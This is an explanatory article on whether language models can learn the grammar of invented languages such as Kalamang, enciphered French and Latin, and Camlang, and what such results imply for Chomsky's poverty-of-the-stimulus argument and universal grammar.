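# Can language models learn the grammar of an invented language, and what would that show about innate grammar?

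## Invented languages, language models and the argument about innate grammar

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict text. An invented language is one that people or a program have made up, such as Esperanto or Klingon. Many of the invented languages used in research are much smaller, with a few dozen words and a handful of rules that an experimenter draws up for a single study. Researchers use such languages to test whether a language model can learn the grammar of a language nobody has ever spoken. They also want to know whether they can learn anything from the results about children, who pick up the grammar of their first language without lessons.

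The question about children comes from an old philosophical dispute. Descartes and Leibniz held that some knowledge does not depend on the senses, while Locke and Hume traced all of it to experience. In the twentieth century the American linguist Noam Chomsky gave the dispute a form that evidence could bear on. He argued that children could not get their grammar from what they hear alone, so they must be born with part of it. *Innateness and Language*, an encyclopedia entry by Dupre, points out that hardly any of his opponents now claim the mind starts as a blank slate. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, one of the main opponents of Chomsky's view, credits infants with many inborn abilities, including spotting patterns and working out what other people have in mind. The two sides disagree about whether any of what children are born with serves only language.

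A model that writes good English was trained on more English than any person could read, so it is hard to separate what it inferred from what was already in its training data. A newly invented language avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which sentences the learner gets. The experimenter also knows exactly which answers are right.

### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

Chomsky's case rests on what linguists call the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, the "stimulus" being the speech that reaches the child. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, a critical study, trace the phrase to a 1980 book in which Chomsky used it without defining it. They complain that later writers have each mixed their own cocktail under that name: children learn fast, adults make slips of the tongue, nobody rewards a toddler for good syntax. Dupre's version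 is tidier. In slightly plainer words it runs:

1. Children come to know some particular rule of their language.
2. They hear a certain limited body of speech, in the situations where people happen to produce it.
3. They have general learning abilities, such as statistical inference, which they also use for things other than language.
4. Those abilities, working on that speech, would not arrive at the rule.

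   *So something else that helps children reach the rule must be innate.*
5. That something is specific to language.

   *So children have innate equipment specific to language, and it is through this that they acquire their grammar.*

Many people accept the halfway conclusion, that children need inborn help, and stop there. They can still think the help is a general feature of human memory or attention. Showing that it is specifically linguistic takes a separate argument, and Dupre says explicitly that the first four premises do not supply one.

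*Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears* (Pearl, 2021), a review for readers outside linguistics, concludes only that children must have prior knowledge or abilities, which need not be innate. A three-year-old may learn one rule with the help of something she learned at two from other sentences. Someone must then explain how she learned the earlier thing, and the chain of explanations has to end in something inborn, since kittens hear speech too and never learn to talk. But the inborn part could be quite unlike a rule of grammar.

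Pullum and Scholz put the argument in a stricter, deductive form. Infants either learn language from data by ordinary generalisation or learn it with the help of inborn linguistic information. Learners who use ordinary generalisation can never learn anything for which they lack crucial evidence. Infants do learn such things, so they are not learners of this kind. The argument is valid, so if these are the only two ways to learn, its conclusion depends on the claim that infants learn things for which they lack crucial evidence. On Pullum and Scholz's reading, infants "lack" evidence even when it exists, if the relevant sentences are so rare that a child cannot count on encountering them.

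### "Is the man who is tall happy?"

The standard example concerns English yes-or-no questions. Pullum and Scholz count eight or nine places where Chomsky discusses it, beginning in 1965.

English speakers turn "The man is happy" into "Is the man happy?" by moving the auxiliary verb *is* to the front. A child who hears many such pairs could infer a linear rule, which refers to the positions of words, such as "move the first auxiliary". She could also infer a hierarchical rule, which refers to phrases and how they nest inside each other, such as "move the auxiliary of the main clause". "The man is happy" has only one auxiliary, so both rules move the same word, and hearing more examples of this kind would not help her choose between them.

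The two rules give different results when the subject contains a clause. In "The man who is tall is happy", the subject is "the man who is tall". The first *is* belongs to the relative clause "who is tall", and the second is the auxiliary of the main clause. The hierarchical rule moves the second *is* to the front, giving "Is the man who is tall happy?", which is grammatical English. The linear rule moves the first *is*, giving "Is the man who tall is happy?", which no English speaker accepts.

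The linear rule still fails if it selects a different auxiliary by position. "Move the second auxiliary" works for this sentence but fails for "The man who is taller than the man who is short is happy", where the right auxiliary is the third. "Move the last auxiliary" fails for "The man is happy that she is here". A subject can grow to any length and contain any number of auxiliaries, so the right auxiliary has no fixed position. Chomsky concluded from cases like these that rules of grammar apply to phrases, never to word positions alone, a principle called structure dependence.

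Chomsky gave two reasons why this should trouble anyone who thinks children learn from what they hear. First, he called the linear rule "simpler and more elementary", because a learner needs only the order of words to state it, whereas the hierarchical rule requires notions such as *main clause*. A general-purpose learner should therefore try the linear rule first, and children should go through a phase of saying "Is the man who tall is happy?" Linguists who agree with him report that children do not make this error, and experiments with young children by Crain and Nakayama in 1987 support them. Second, Chomsky held that a person might go through much of life without encountering a sentence that decides between the two rules.

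He offered no count, and Pullum and Scholz responded that linguists had never done the empirical work. They listed five steps: describe exactly what the child comes to know, specify the sentences that would settle it, show that an ordinary learner could not learn it without those sentences, show that children do not hear them, and show that children do acquire the rule. They judged that none of the four best-known cases, including this one, met the standard. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, answered that the deciding sentences matter only if there are enough of them, and that there are not. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) reports their estimate as below 0.1 percent of the sentences that adults address to children, and its own count as 0.22 percent,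 or about one sentence in 450. Whether that is a little or a lot depends on how good the learner is.

A child who hears "Is the man who is tall happy?" every day has still not ruled out every wrong rule for forming questions. The sentence refutes the linear rule, but it is compatible with a looser rule that lets any auxiliary move. To exclude the looser rule, the child would need to know that "Is the man who tall is happy?" is ungrammatical. Adults seldom tell children such things, and Pearl reports that children seem to ignore explicit corrections when they get them.

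The deciding questions are direct evidence, meaning examples of the construction at issue. Indirect evidence comes from related constructions. For example, a child may notice that "The man who is tall is happy" and "He is happy" can describe the same man, and conclude that "the man who is tall" behaves as one unit, just as *he* does. She might then apply the idea of units to questions. A main aim of researchers who use models is to find out how much can be learned from indirect evidence.

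The question rule is the most famous case, but there are others. English speakers know that "Ann bought bread and cheese" has no corresponding question "What did Ann buy bread and?", though nobody warned them against it and many similar questions are fine. Dupre notes that an opponent of innate grammar has to answer every such case, since a single one that held up would be enough to show that some grammar is innate.

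### Inductive bias

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when the data fit both. Every learner, whether child or machine, has such a bias, because without one it could not generalize beyond the examples it has seen.

An inductive bias need not be specific to language. Pearl illustrates this with the position of *what*. Suppose a child is weighing a narrow rule, on which *what* must stand at the front of its clause ("What did this penguin do?"), against a wide one, on which it may also stay in place ("This penguin did what?"). The wide rule allows every sentence that the narrow rule allows, so no correct sentence could show that the wide rule is wrong. A learner can still choose between them by comparing how probable each rule makes the sentences it hears. If the narrow rule allows three sentence patterns and the wide rule six, all equally likely, then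 each sentence that fits both is twice as probable under the narrow rule. Ten such sentences are together 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as probable under the narrow rule. This preference for tight-fitting explanations would work just as well for guessing the rules of a card game.

Pearl also lists what people have to agree on before they can say whether the stimulus is poor: what the correct rule is, which rival rules the child considers, what the child hears, and how much of it the child can use. Much of the dispute comes from people who differ on one of these points but argue about another.

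### What universal grammar is supposed to be

Universal grammar is the inborn knowledge or set of limits, specific to language, that Chomsky and others believe all humans share. Some writers use the name for *any* inborn help with language, linguistic or otherwise, and in that sense its existence is nearly impossible to deny. *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, 2011), which Chomsky co-wrote, describes the aim as discovering "invariant properties of human languages" that reflect what the mind contributes.

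Chomsky's view of how much grammar is innate has changed considerably since the 1960s. In his 1965 theory, as Dupre describes it, a child is born with knowledge of which kinds of rule are possible, a scheme for analysing the sentences she hears, and a measure for choosing the best grammar among those that fit. By the early 1980s Chomsky had moved to "principles and parameters". Principles hold for all languages and need no learning. Parameters are like switches with a few settings. For example, verbs come before their objects in English and after them in Japanese, and a child should need only a handful of sentences to work out which kind of language she is hearing. This made learning easy, but the child would have to be born with the full range of settings, and someone would have to explain how they evolved.

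The Minimalist Program, which Chomsky set out in 1995, greatly reduced the part of grammar assumed to be inborn. It centres on a single operation called Merge, which combines two expressions into a larger one. For example, *the* and *man* make *the man*, which can itself become part of a larger phrase, and so on without limit. Some linguists hope that Merge, together with older systems for thought and speech, will account for most of what the earlier theories explained. Dupre says that this remains to be shown. An experiment with language models that counts against a detailed inborn rulebook may therefore not count against the claim about Merge.

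Every version of universal grammar implies that there are some languages children could not learn in the ordinary way. Chomsky was already giving examples in the 1960s, such as a language that forms questions by reversing the order of all the words in the statement. Linguists now call these impossible languages, meaning invented languages with rules that no known human language has and that linguists think none could have. Chomsky added that people might still work out such a language as a puzzle, using other parts of their intelligence, but he predicted that they would go about it differently from learning an ordinary language.

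### How a model is trained, and how it meets a new language

Training a language model requires a great deal of text and no grammar. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, the model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this with the token that really came next and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the right token would have been a little more probable. Then it moves on to more text. Multiplying the probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole:

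$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model goes through a very large collection of text in this way. Developers usually follow it with shorter training in following instructions and holding a conversation.

The collection is large beyond any comparison with childhood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, a supplement to Dupre's entry, cites an estimate that children are exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, against tens of trillions of tokens for recent large models. Five years at the top rate come to 35 million words, and ten trillion tokens are nearly 300,000 times that. (A token is not quite a word, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.)

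A toy language can illustrate the ways a model might encounter a new one. Let *tal* mean "the man", *mo* "is", *dob* "happy", *ve* "who" and *rin* "tall". The statement *tal mo dob* becomes the question *mo tal dob*. The test sentence is *tal ve mo rin mo dob*, "the man who is tall is happy". The hierarchical rule turns it into *mo tal ve mo rin dob*, and the linear rule turns it into *mo tal ve rin mo dob*.

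An experimenter can put the language into the prompt, the text that a user gives to a trained model. In-context learning means using what is in the prompt without any change to the model's weights. The prompt may give a word list and state the rules, for example that a question is formed by moving the *mo* of the main clause to the front. A model that then answers correctly has followed a description. Alternatively, the prompt may contain only examples, such as a dozen statements with their questions, and the model has to work out the rule. If all the examples are as simple as *tal mo dob*, the model faces the same problem as the child, except that it has already been trained on an enormous number of English questions. Because the toy language is English with invented words, a correct answer might come entirely from that training. Languages with a public following also raise the worry of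 contamination, which is the presence in the training data of material, such as the Esperanto textbooks on the web, that helps a model pass a test without the ability the test is meant to measure.

Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on text in the invented language and, unlike prompting, changes its weights. The model can train on far more of the language than would fit in a prompt, but it still starts from weights shaped by English and other human languages.

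Only training from scratch removes that head start. The experimenter starts with random weights and trains the model only on chosen text. That text may be entirely in the invented language, or it may be about as much ordinary English as a child hears. The experimenter can also remove every English sentence that would settle the rule, to see whether the model learns it from indirect evidence. This arrangement comes closest to testing the premise that general learning could not arrive at the rule from the speech children hear, though linguists dispute how much can be concluded about children from a machine's success.

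A network that starts with random weights still has an inductive bias, because its design favours some patterns over others before training. Most current models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to connect words that are far apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that this design contains something like the preference for hierarchy that Chomsky attributed to children. If so, a transformer's success would be weaker evidence that learners can learn grammar without that preference.

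### How researchers score the results

When the task is to produce or translate sentences, the strictest score is exact match, the share of answers that match the correct answer character for character. A more lenient score, chrF, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short runs of characters the model's answer shares with the correct one. It can give a model substantial credit even when the model has learned the wrong rule. For example, a model that applies the linear rule to the toy language and writes *mo tal ve rin mo dob* scores 0 on exact match but 52 on chrF with its usual settings, because all the words are right and several are next to the correct words.

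Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big),$$

so a perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

Checking whether a language model assigns higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones does not work as a test of its grammar, because probability reflects much besides grammar. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, give an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It assigned "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical sentence was about 64 times more probable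 because its words are more common.

Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect and of which only one is grammatical, and check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned agreement should give *are* a higher probability than *is*, even though the nearest noun is singular. The words before the verb are identical in both versions, so their own probability doesn't affect the comparison. A model that guesses will score 50 percent. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), who doubt that current models threaten Chomsky's approach, also use this test in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*. They call it extremely lenient because a model passes however small its preference for the grammatical sentence.

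## Teaching a model the rules from a grammar book

Children learn their first language without a grammar book, so a model that follows one skips the hardest part of their task, which is working out the rules. Its success could still show that it can apply a grammar that is new to it, but even that is hard to establish because grammar books contain more than rules.

A linguist's grammar mixes explanations with translated examples. Each example usually has a gloss, a line giving the meaning or function of each part of every word. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, reproduce an example from Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea, that begins *bal se sor=at na*, "the dog ate the fish". The gloss identifies *bal* as "dog", *sor* as "fish", *at* as the marker of an object and *na* as "consume". The glossed example is enough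 to show that the object comes before the verb and takes *at*, even without the book's explanations. So a model that translates well with a grammar book in its prompt may have applied the rules or copied the pattern of the examples.

### Kalamang from one grammar book

Tanzer and colleagues introduced the task in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2024). They chose Kalamang, a natural language that linguists have only recently described, because they wanted a language that models had not seen in pretraining, though some Kalamang text may have contaminated the training data. They gave models a word list, translated sentences and passages from a 500-page grammar, and asked for translations of 100 sentences, half into Kalamang and half from it. Later models could take the whole book in a prompt, and it improved their translations, so it seemed that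 a model could make direct use of a linguist's description.

Aycock and colleagues doubted that earlier tests had shown a model learning a language's rules from a grammar book. The test sentences were short and easy, and the person whose translations served as the human benchmark could have learned from the test while taking it. Most importantly, nobody had separated the book's explanations from its examples. The researchers did this by hand, dividing the book into about 18,000 tokens of examples and word pairs and about 81,000 tokens of explanation. They then gave different parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, and scored its translations with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words and pairs of neighbouring words.

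| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 99,600 |
| Explanations without examples | 22.6 | 27.5 | 81,300 |
| Examples and word pairs as the book prints them | 30.8 | 34.7 | 18,300 |
| Example sentences with glosses, tidied up | 33.7 | 32.8 | 22,700 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 | 9,000 |
| Five examples picked for each word | 38.9 | 33.4 | 800 |

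Explanations make up four-fifths of the book, yet the model scored only 0.7 points higher translating into Kalamang with the whole book than with its glossed examples alone. It scored 4.5 points higher with five examples for each word of the sentence being translated, under a thousand tokens in total, than with the whole book.

The explanations alone raised the score from 11.0 to 22.6, but they mention Kalamang words, and a bare word list with no grammar scored 29.1. Aycock and colleagues compared each prompt's score with the share of the test vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. A straight line fitted the results closely in both translation directions, so they could explain the scores by the words each prompt contained, without assuming that the model also learned rules from the explanations.

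They found much the same with two languages in which Gemini already had some ability. In Nepali, the book made hardly any difference. In Guarani, a language of Paraguay, it lowered Gemini's scores. Gemini scored 26.6 with no help, 25.8 with the book's examples, 22.2 with the whole book and 19.3 with the explanations alone. They also fine-tuned a small translation model, NLLB, on the Kalamang example sentences. After about an hour of training on a single graphics processor, it scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book.

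Supplying words helps with invented languages too, and with newer models. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested models on 21 existing invented languages, including Klingon and Esperanto. In one experiment, they added dictionary entries for the words in each sentence and asked for an English translation. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, gained an average of 9.8 chrF++ points on languages whose creators had made up the vocabulary, and 5.1 on languages that borrowed words from existing ones. A model can guess without a dictionary that *dignitate* in Interlingua means "dignity", but it can't do this with Kotava, whose vocabulary doesn't resemble that of any natural language.

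Translation may be a poor test of grammar, because chrF++, like chrF, penalizes wrong forms only lightly, and a model that is good at English can often guess how three known words fit together. Aycock and colleagues therefore gave Gemini two tasks that depend more on grammar. One was to tell a Kalamang sentence from a copy with two words swapped or all of them shuffled, and the other was to write the gloss for a sentence.

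The book's prose didn't help here either. In glossing, Gemini identified 45.4 percent of the pieces of words correctly with the examples, 40.1 percent with the whole book and 21.0 percent with the explanations alone. The best results on both tasks came from a prompt that combined the examples with a summary of the language's main features, such as its word order and noun cases, which the researchers took from a database of the world's languages. This prompt scored 46.1 percent in glossing, and on the altered sentences it beat the examples alone by up to 3 points and the whole book by up to 8. The researchers conclude that a model can use grammatical information if it comes in a convenient form and the task calls for it. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about translation, since the glossing test had 97 sentences and the gain of 0.7 points over the examples alone amounts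 to a few pieces of words.

*LingGym* (2025), a test modelled on the work of field linguists, further supports the positive half of that conclusion. Adding grammatical descriptions to the prompt improved results across model families and sizes, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1 32B, scored about 81 percent. Encouraging models to reason step by step did not consistently help.

### French and Latin in disguise

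Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, thought the question was still open because a grammar book with its examples removed might confuse a model for reasons unrelated to its ability to follow rules. Nobody knows, also, how much of a natural language, however obscure, a model has already learned, perhaps from a related language. The researchers wanted new languages with grammars as irregular as real ones, so they enciphered French and Latin.

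The researchers used a cipher that replaces some letters with a single other letter and some with a pair. The replacements stay the same throughout a language, so a French ending is still recognisable as an ending after encipherment. A simpler cipher, in which each letter stands for another, would not have worked because current models can decode it. Modern ciphers are secure, but they destroy the repeated endings that a grammar describes.

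In one of these languages, *cheval* ("horse") becomes *jeugzorc*. The French plural is *chevaux*, not *chevals*, so the correct plural here is *jeugzorvàt*, and the easy mistake is to use the ordinary plural ending and write *jeugzorcçà*. The model gets a dictionary entry for *jeugzorc* and an excerpt from a grammar in the same cipher. The rule in this cipher is that nouns ending in *-orc* typically change to *-orvàt* in the plural, apart from a list of exceptions. To answer correctly, the model has to look up the noun, notice its ending, check that it is not an exception and make the change. For some of the French items, the researchers also reversed the letters, which turned suffixes into prefixes, so they had to rewrite the grammar to match.

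The researchers tested 14 kinds of construction with 100 items each. Every item had its own cipher key, which made 1,400 languages that differed on the surface. One version of the prompt contained only the relevant dictionary entries, a second added the translated examples from the grammar excerpt, and a third added the excerpt's explanations as well. All three contained the same dictionary entries, so vocabulary, which accounted for the Kalamang scores, could not explain a difference between them. They gave full marks only for exact matches, allowing some freedom of word order in Latin, and half marks for an adjective on the wrong side of its noun.

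The tests, run in December 2024, used the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini. When the model translated into the invented languages and had room to reason before answering, it averaged 0.0 percent with the dictionary alone, 1.8 percent with the examples added and 9.5 percent with the full excerpts. The effect was much larger for plain plural nouns, the easiest construction, where the scores were 0, 15 and 66 percent. Copying can't explain the rise from 15 to 66 percent, because both prompts contained the same examples. The zeros with the dictionary alone also show that the model had not recognized the language as French.

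The scores then fell steeply. The model scored 31 percent on masculine plural nouns with an adjective, but only 3 percent on feminine ones, because the dictionary lists adjectives in the masculine and the feminine phrase therefore requires one more change of form. It scored 20 percent on verb forms alone and 8 percent on verbs with a plural noun. It got nothing right on phrases like "the crosses that we chose", where French makes the participle agree with the object. In enciphered Latin, it scored no higher than 3 percent on any construction.

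Two differences may help reconcile these results with those from Kalamang. Marmonier and colleagues gave the model only the passages it needed, whereas Gemini had to find them in a book of 100,000 tokens. Their scoring also gave no credit for a right stem with a wrong ending, so it directly tested the grammar that the explanations covered. If Gemini had learned a few simple rules from the Kalamang book, its chrF++ score might barely have changed.

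The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on about 5,000 worked solutions in languages made from French, each with a new cipher. They reworded the grammar excerpts so that the model could not memorise them. Its average score with the full excerpts rose from 9.5 to 62.9 percent, and its score on the participle rule rose from 0 to 90 percent. But it did no better than before at translating into enciphered Latin, which they had kept out of the training, and it got worse at translating from enciphered Latin into English. So the training had taught the model to apply the kinds of rule that French has, whatever the cipher, but had not made it better at following grammars in general.

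Marmonier and colleagues tested one small model and call their positive result an "existence proof". This means that at least one model can learn something from grammatical explanations in favourable conditions.

### Camlang

Enciphered French still follows the rules of French, and a model has read about rules of those kinds many times. *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Camlang, a language built from scratch. A Cambridge linguistics student with experience of inventing languages led the design, and three other students from Cambridge and Oxford helped to refine it. They took features from unrelated language families. The vowels in a word have to match, as in Turkish, and the first consonant of a word can change depending on what comes before it, as in Welsh. Each feature occurs in some human language, but the designers know of no language that combines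 them all. They deliberately avoided unnatural rules, because a failure to learn those would be hard to interpret.

The team improved Camlang in three rounds. In each, four linguistics students independently translated the same English sentences or dialogues using the current grammar book and dictionary. Some differences between their translations were stylistic, but others exposed vague rules or missing constructions, and the team then revised the book. The translations agreed more closely in the third round than in the first, even though the material was harder. The finished dictionary has 1,511 entries. Nearly half are newly generated roots, and most of the others derive from existing Camlang words, such as *kökkys* ("hope"), from *kök* ("to look"). A few are deliberately recognisable loans, such as *rajdiw* ("radio"). The team has kept the full book and dictionary private so that they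 don't end up in training data.

The test consisted of 47 multiple-choice commonsense questions translated into Camlang. One question was how a cat could get to another continent, and the answer was by ship. Models answer such questions easily in English, so a wrong answer in Camlang probably reflects trouble with the language. Each question had six options, so guessing would get about 17 percent right.

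One Camlang word is enough to show what a reader of these questions is up against. *Lichéwcymyśür* means "when you are answering". The grammar analyses it into seven pieces, and not one of them appears in the word in its basic form. (Capital letters stand for vowels that change to match their neighbours.)

| Basic form | Function | In the finished word |
|---|---|---|
| *lI* | "you", attached as a possessor | *li* |
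| *x* | links a noun to what it belongs with | visible only in the change of *c* to *ch* |
| *cew* | "answer" | *chéw* |
| a copy of the start of the verb | action in progress | *cy* |
| *mA* | turns a verb into a noun | *my* |
| *s* | genitive case | merged into *ś* |
| *jUr* | "at" | *śür*, together with the *s* |

Together, the pieces mean something like "at your being in the middle of answering". English uses a clause with its own subject and verb, while Camlang turns the verb into a noun, gives it a possessor and adds an ending that means "at".

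Joining the pieces gives *lixcéwcemasjur*, which is not a word of Camlang. In the real form, the linking *x* merges with the following *c* to make *ch*, as in *kityb-chog*, "desk", which combines *kityb*, "book", with *cog*, "table". The vowels of the copied syllable and of *mA* both weaken to *y* because a rule reduces unstressed vowels. The *s* and the *j* fuse into *ś*, and the last vowel becomes *ü* to match the front vowel of the verb. A learner also has to apply the sound rules in the right order.

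A reader has to do all this in reverse. The dictionary has no entry for *lichéwcymyśür* or *chéw*. The reader must guess that the *ch* was once a *c*, infer that a linking *x* changed it, look up *cew*, recognise *cy* as a reduced copy of the verb's beginning, and so on. A mistake at the first step leads the reader to the wrong page of the dictionary.

Liu and colleagues tested five models. The OpenAI models either searched the grammar and dictionary with software tools or had the full text of both in the prompt. The table shows the better result for each model.

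| Participant (version) | English | Camlang | Right answer, no mistake about meaning in the explanation | Right answer, explanation complete and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 89.4% | 21.3% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 91.5% | 25.5% | 6.4% | 0% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 97.9% | 46.8% | 10.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 85.1% | 40.4% | 4.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 95.7% | 46.8% | 29.8% | 2.1% |
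| One human participant | 91.5% | 87.2% | 68.1% | 55.3% |

The abstract gives GPT-5's score in English as 98 percent, but in the detailed results o3 scored 98 percent and GPT-5 scored just under 96. The discrepancy hardly affects the contrast with Camlang, where GPT-5 answered 22 of the 47 questions correctly and the human participant answered 41.

That participant was a first-year linguistics student at Oxford who spent about eleven minutes on each question. The result shows that the book and dictionary contain enough information for someone to solve the questions. It is weak evidence about people in general, because most adults have never split a word into its grammatical parts and might well give up on one like *lichéwcymyśür*.

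Search tools lowered the models' scores, from 46.8 to 27.7 percent for o3 and from 46.8 to 42.6 percent for GPT-5. Searching for a word as it appears in the question often finds nothing, because the dictionary lists basic forms. With the whole text in the prompt, a model can at least match the word to an entry it resembles.

The last two columns of the table are based on the explanations for the correct answers. One annotator judged whether each explanation showed a correct analysis of the question's structure, a correct reading of its meaning, and an understanding of the options. Another annotator checked each judgement.

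One question shows why the researchers had the explanations checked as well as the answers. It says that a child wants to survive and asks what he needs to do, with options that include studying, falling down, playing and eating. Every system the researchers compared on this question correctly chose eating. GPT-4o searched the dictionary and reported in its explanation that it had not found five of the question's six words. It chose eating because *e ghöt*, "he needs to eat", seemed "a simple and direct match", so it reached the right answer without understanding the question. In the whole test GPT-4o answered ten questions correctly, close to the eight expected from guessing, and the annotators judged all ten explanations wrong and incomplete on all three points.

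GPT-5's near-zero score in the last column reflects how much it wrote down as well as how much it understood. The 2.1 percent in the table is a single question from the run with tools. With the full text in its prompt, GPT-5 gave 22 correct answers, but none met the strictest standard. Ten of its explanations analysed the question's structure completely and correctly, and 13 did so for its meaning, but in 20 of the 22 it interpreted the options correctly without spelling them out in full. A written explanation is also an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer. The fairer figure is the 29.8 percent of questions that GPT-5 answered correctly with no mistake about meaning, which is well below the student's 68.1 percent and far above the other models' results.

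Liu and colleagues call their results preliminary. Their test had 47 questions, so each answer is worth about two percentage points, and all the models date from August 2025 or before. Tests of later models on other invented languages don't fill this gap. In 2026, Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash translate Klingon, Toki Pona and other languages without a grammar book, which measured what the models already knew. The 47 percent score therefore describes the best models of summer 2025 and is not an upper limit for later ones.

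### Rules without examples

All these studies supplied examples along with the grammar, so it took careful design to separate the effects of the two. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the rules of small fictional languages in ordinary English and gives no examples of correct output, although the prompt for one translation task does contain an example sentence. The paper argues against a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, which holds that a language model only reproduces surface patterns, such as which words tend to follow which. If that were true, a model should fail whenever the rules require text unlike anything in its training data.

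They again used older models: GPT-4o, Qwen3 with and without step-by-step reasoning, OLMo 2, and a version of Llama 3 that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each model attempted each task 50 times.

The first set of tasks tests whether models merely echo odd material from the prompt. The researchers listed pairs of letters that rarely occur together in English, then asked either for an ordinary English story or for a story in a new language built from those pairs. In GPT-4o's typical output, the rare pairs made up 0.2 percent of all letter pairs in the English story and 57 percent in the invented-language story. Having the list in the prompt was therefore not enough to make the model use the pairs often. Only Llama showed no reliable difference between the two kinds of story.

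In a second set, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to each main verb and mark it with *-qw*. When the instructions stressed that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, the paired verbs became less similar in every model. This goes against a strong pattern in English text, where neighbouring verbs usually belong to the same scene.

The translation tasks were the hardest, and the most informative because they have an answer key. One combines about 15 rules. In the first of its two languages, *-qw* marks the past, *-jx* the present and *-kz* the future. In the second, *-jx* marks the past, *-kz* the present and *-qw* the future, so a model that copies *-qw* turns a past-tense sentence into a future-tense one. All the models came closer to the key than random strings did, and some outputs matched it exactly. Most of the models did much worse on a further task, which replaced letters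 with digits and punctuation so that the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen3 with reasoning had a median similarity to the key of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, and occasionally matched it exactly. The median was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

Zimmerman and colleagues rest their case on those occasional successes and say they are claiming only that such successes exist. Their logic is sound as far as it goes. They are attacking the view that surface patterns can explain everything a model produces, and one clear counterexample would refute it, provided that luck, memorization and copying cannot account for the example. Luck is not a serious explanation for an exact match under 15 interlocking rules. The researchers also searched eight large training collections for 19 telltale strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.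 That makes memorization unlikely, though they cannot rule it out for models whose training data are secret.

An existence claim doesn't establish how often a model will succeed, or with which rules. Measuring that requires a score over a fixed set of questions, like Camlang's. An existence claim also doesn't establish what goes on inside the model, and the researchers say they are not claiming human-like understanding. In such a design, a failure is weak evidence that the model hasn't grasped a rule, since it may have understood the rule but been unable to write the strange string it required.

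Zimmerman and colleagues suggest, in a footnote they label "very speculative", that their results might challenge strong forms of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument and of universal grammar, since models learn abstract structure from statistics alone. The experiments give little support to this suggestion, because the models already knew English and the prompt stated the rules in English. Chomsky's opponents would need evidence from a learner that finds the rules without being told them.

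## Working out the rules from examples

In linguistics problem sets, students work out the rules of a language they have never seen from a page of its words or sentences. A language model that solves such a problem has found a rule that nobody stated for it, though its pretraining data probably included some linguistics textbooks.

### Sound rules in 30 small languages

For *Large linguistic models* (2023, revised in 2025 to include newer models), Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes wrote 30 problems in phonology, the study of how languages organise their sounds. For each problem they made up 40 words that all obey one sound rule. The words were not available online, so no model could have memorised the answers. In the prompt, they listed the sounds to watch and asked for a rule in the notation A → B / C _ D, which means that A becomes B between C and D.

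One of the word lists includes *affo*, *uvvilis*, *pozzija*, *amessi*, *voluʒʒip*, *ahtapo*, *hao* and *kurx*, where ʒ is the consonant in the middle of "measure". Its fricatives, which are hissing or breathy consonants such as *f*, *v*, *s*, *z* and *h*, can be single or double. The double ones, as in *affo* and *pozzija*, always have a vowel on each side. The single ones appear only at the start of a word (*hao*), at the end (*uvvilis*) or next to another consonant (*ahtapo*). The whole list therefore follows one rule, that a fricative doubles between vowels.

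OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, gave this rule. GPT-4's rule included the doubling, but only before unstressed vowels, even though the list does not mark stress. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave a rule that consonants double before any vowel, but *hao* is a counterexample. GPT-3.5 missed the doubling and gave seven unrelated rules, including one that turned *s* into *sh*.

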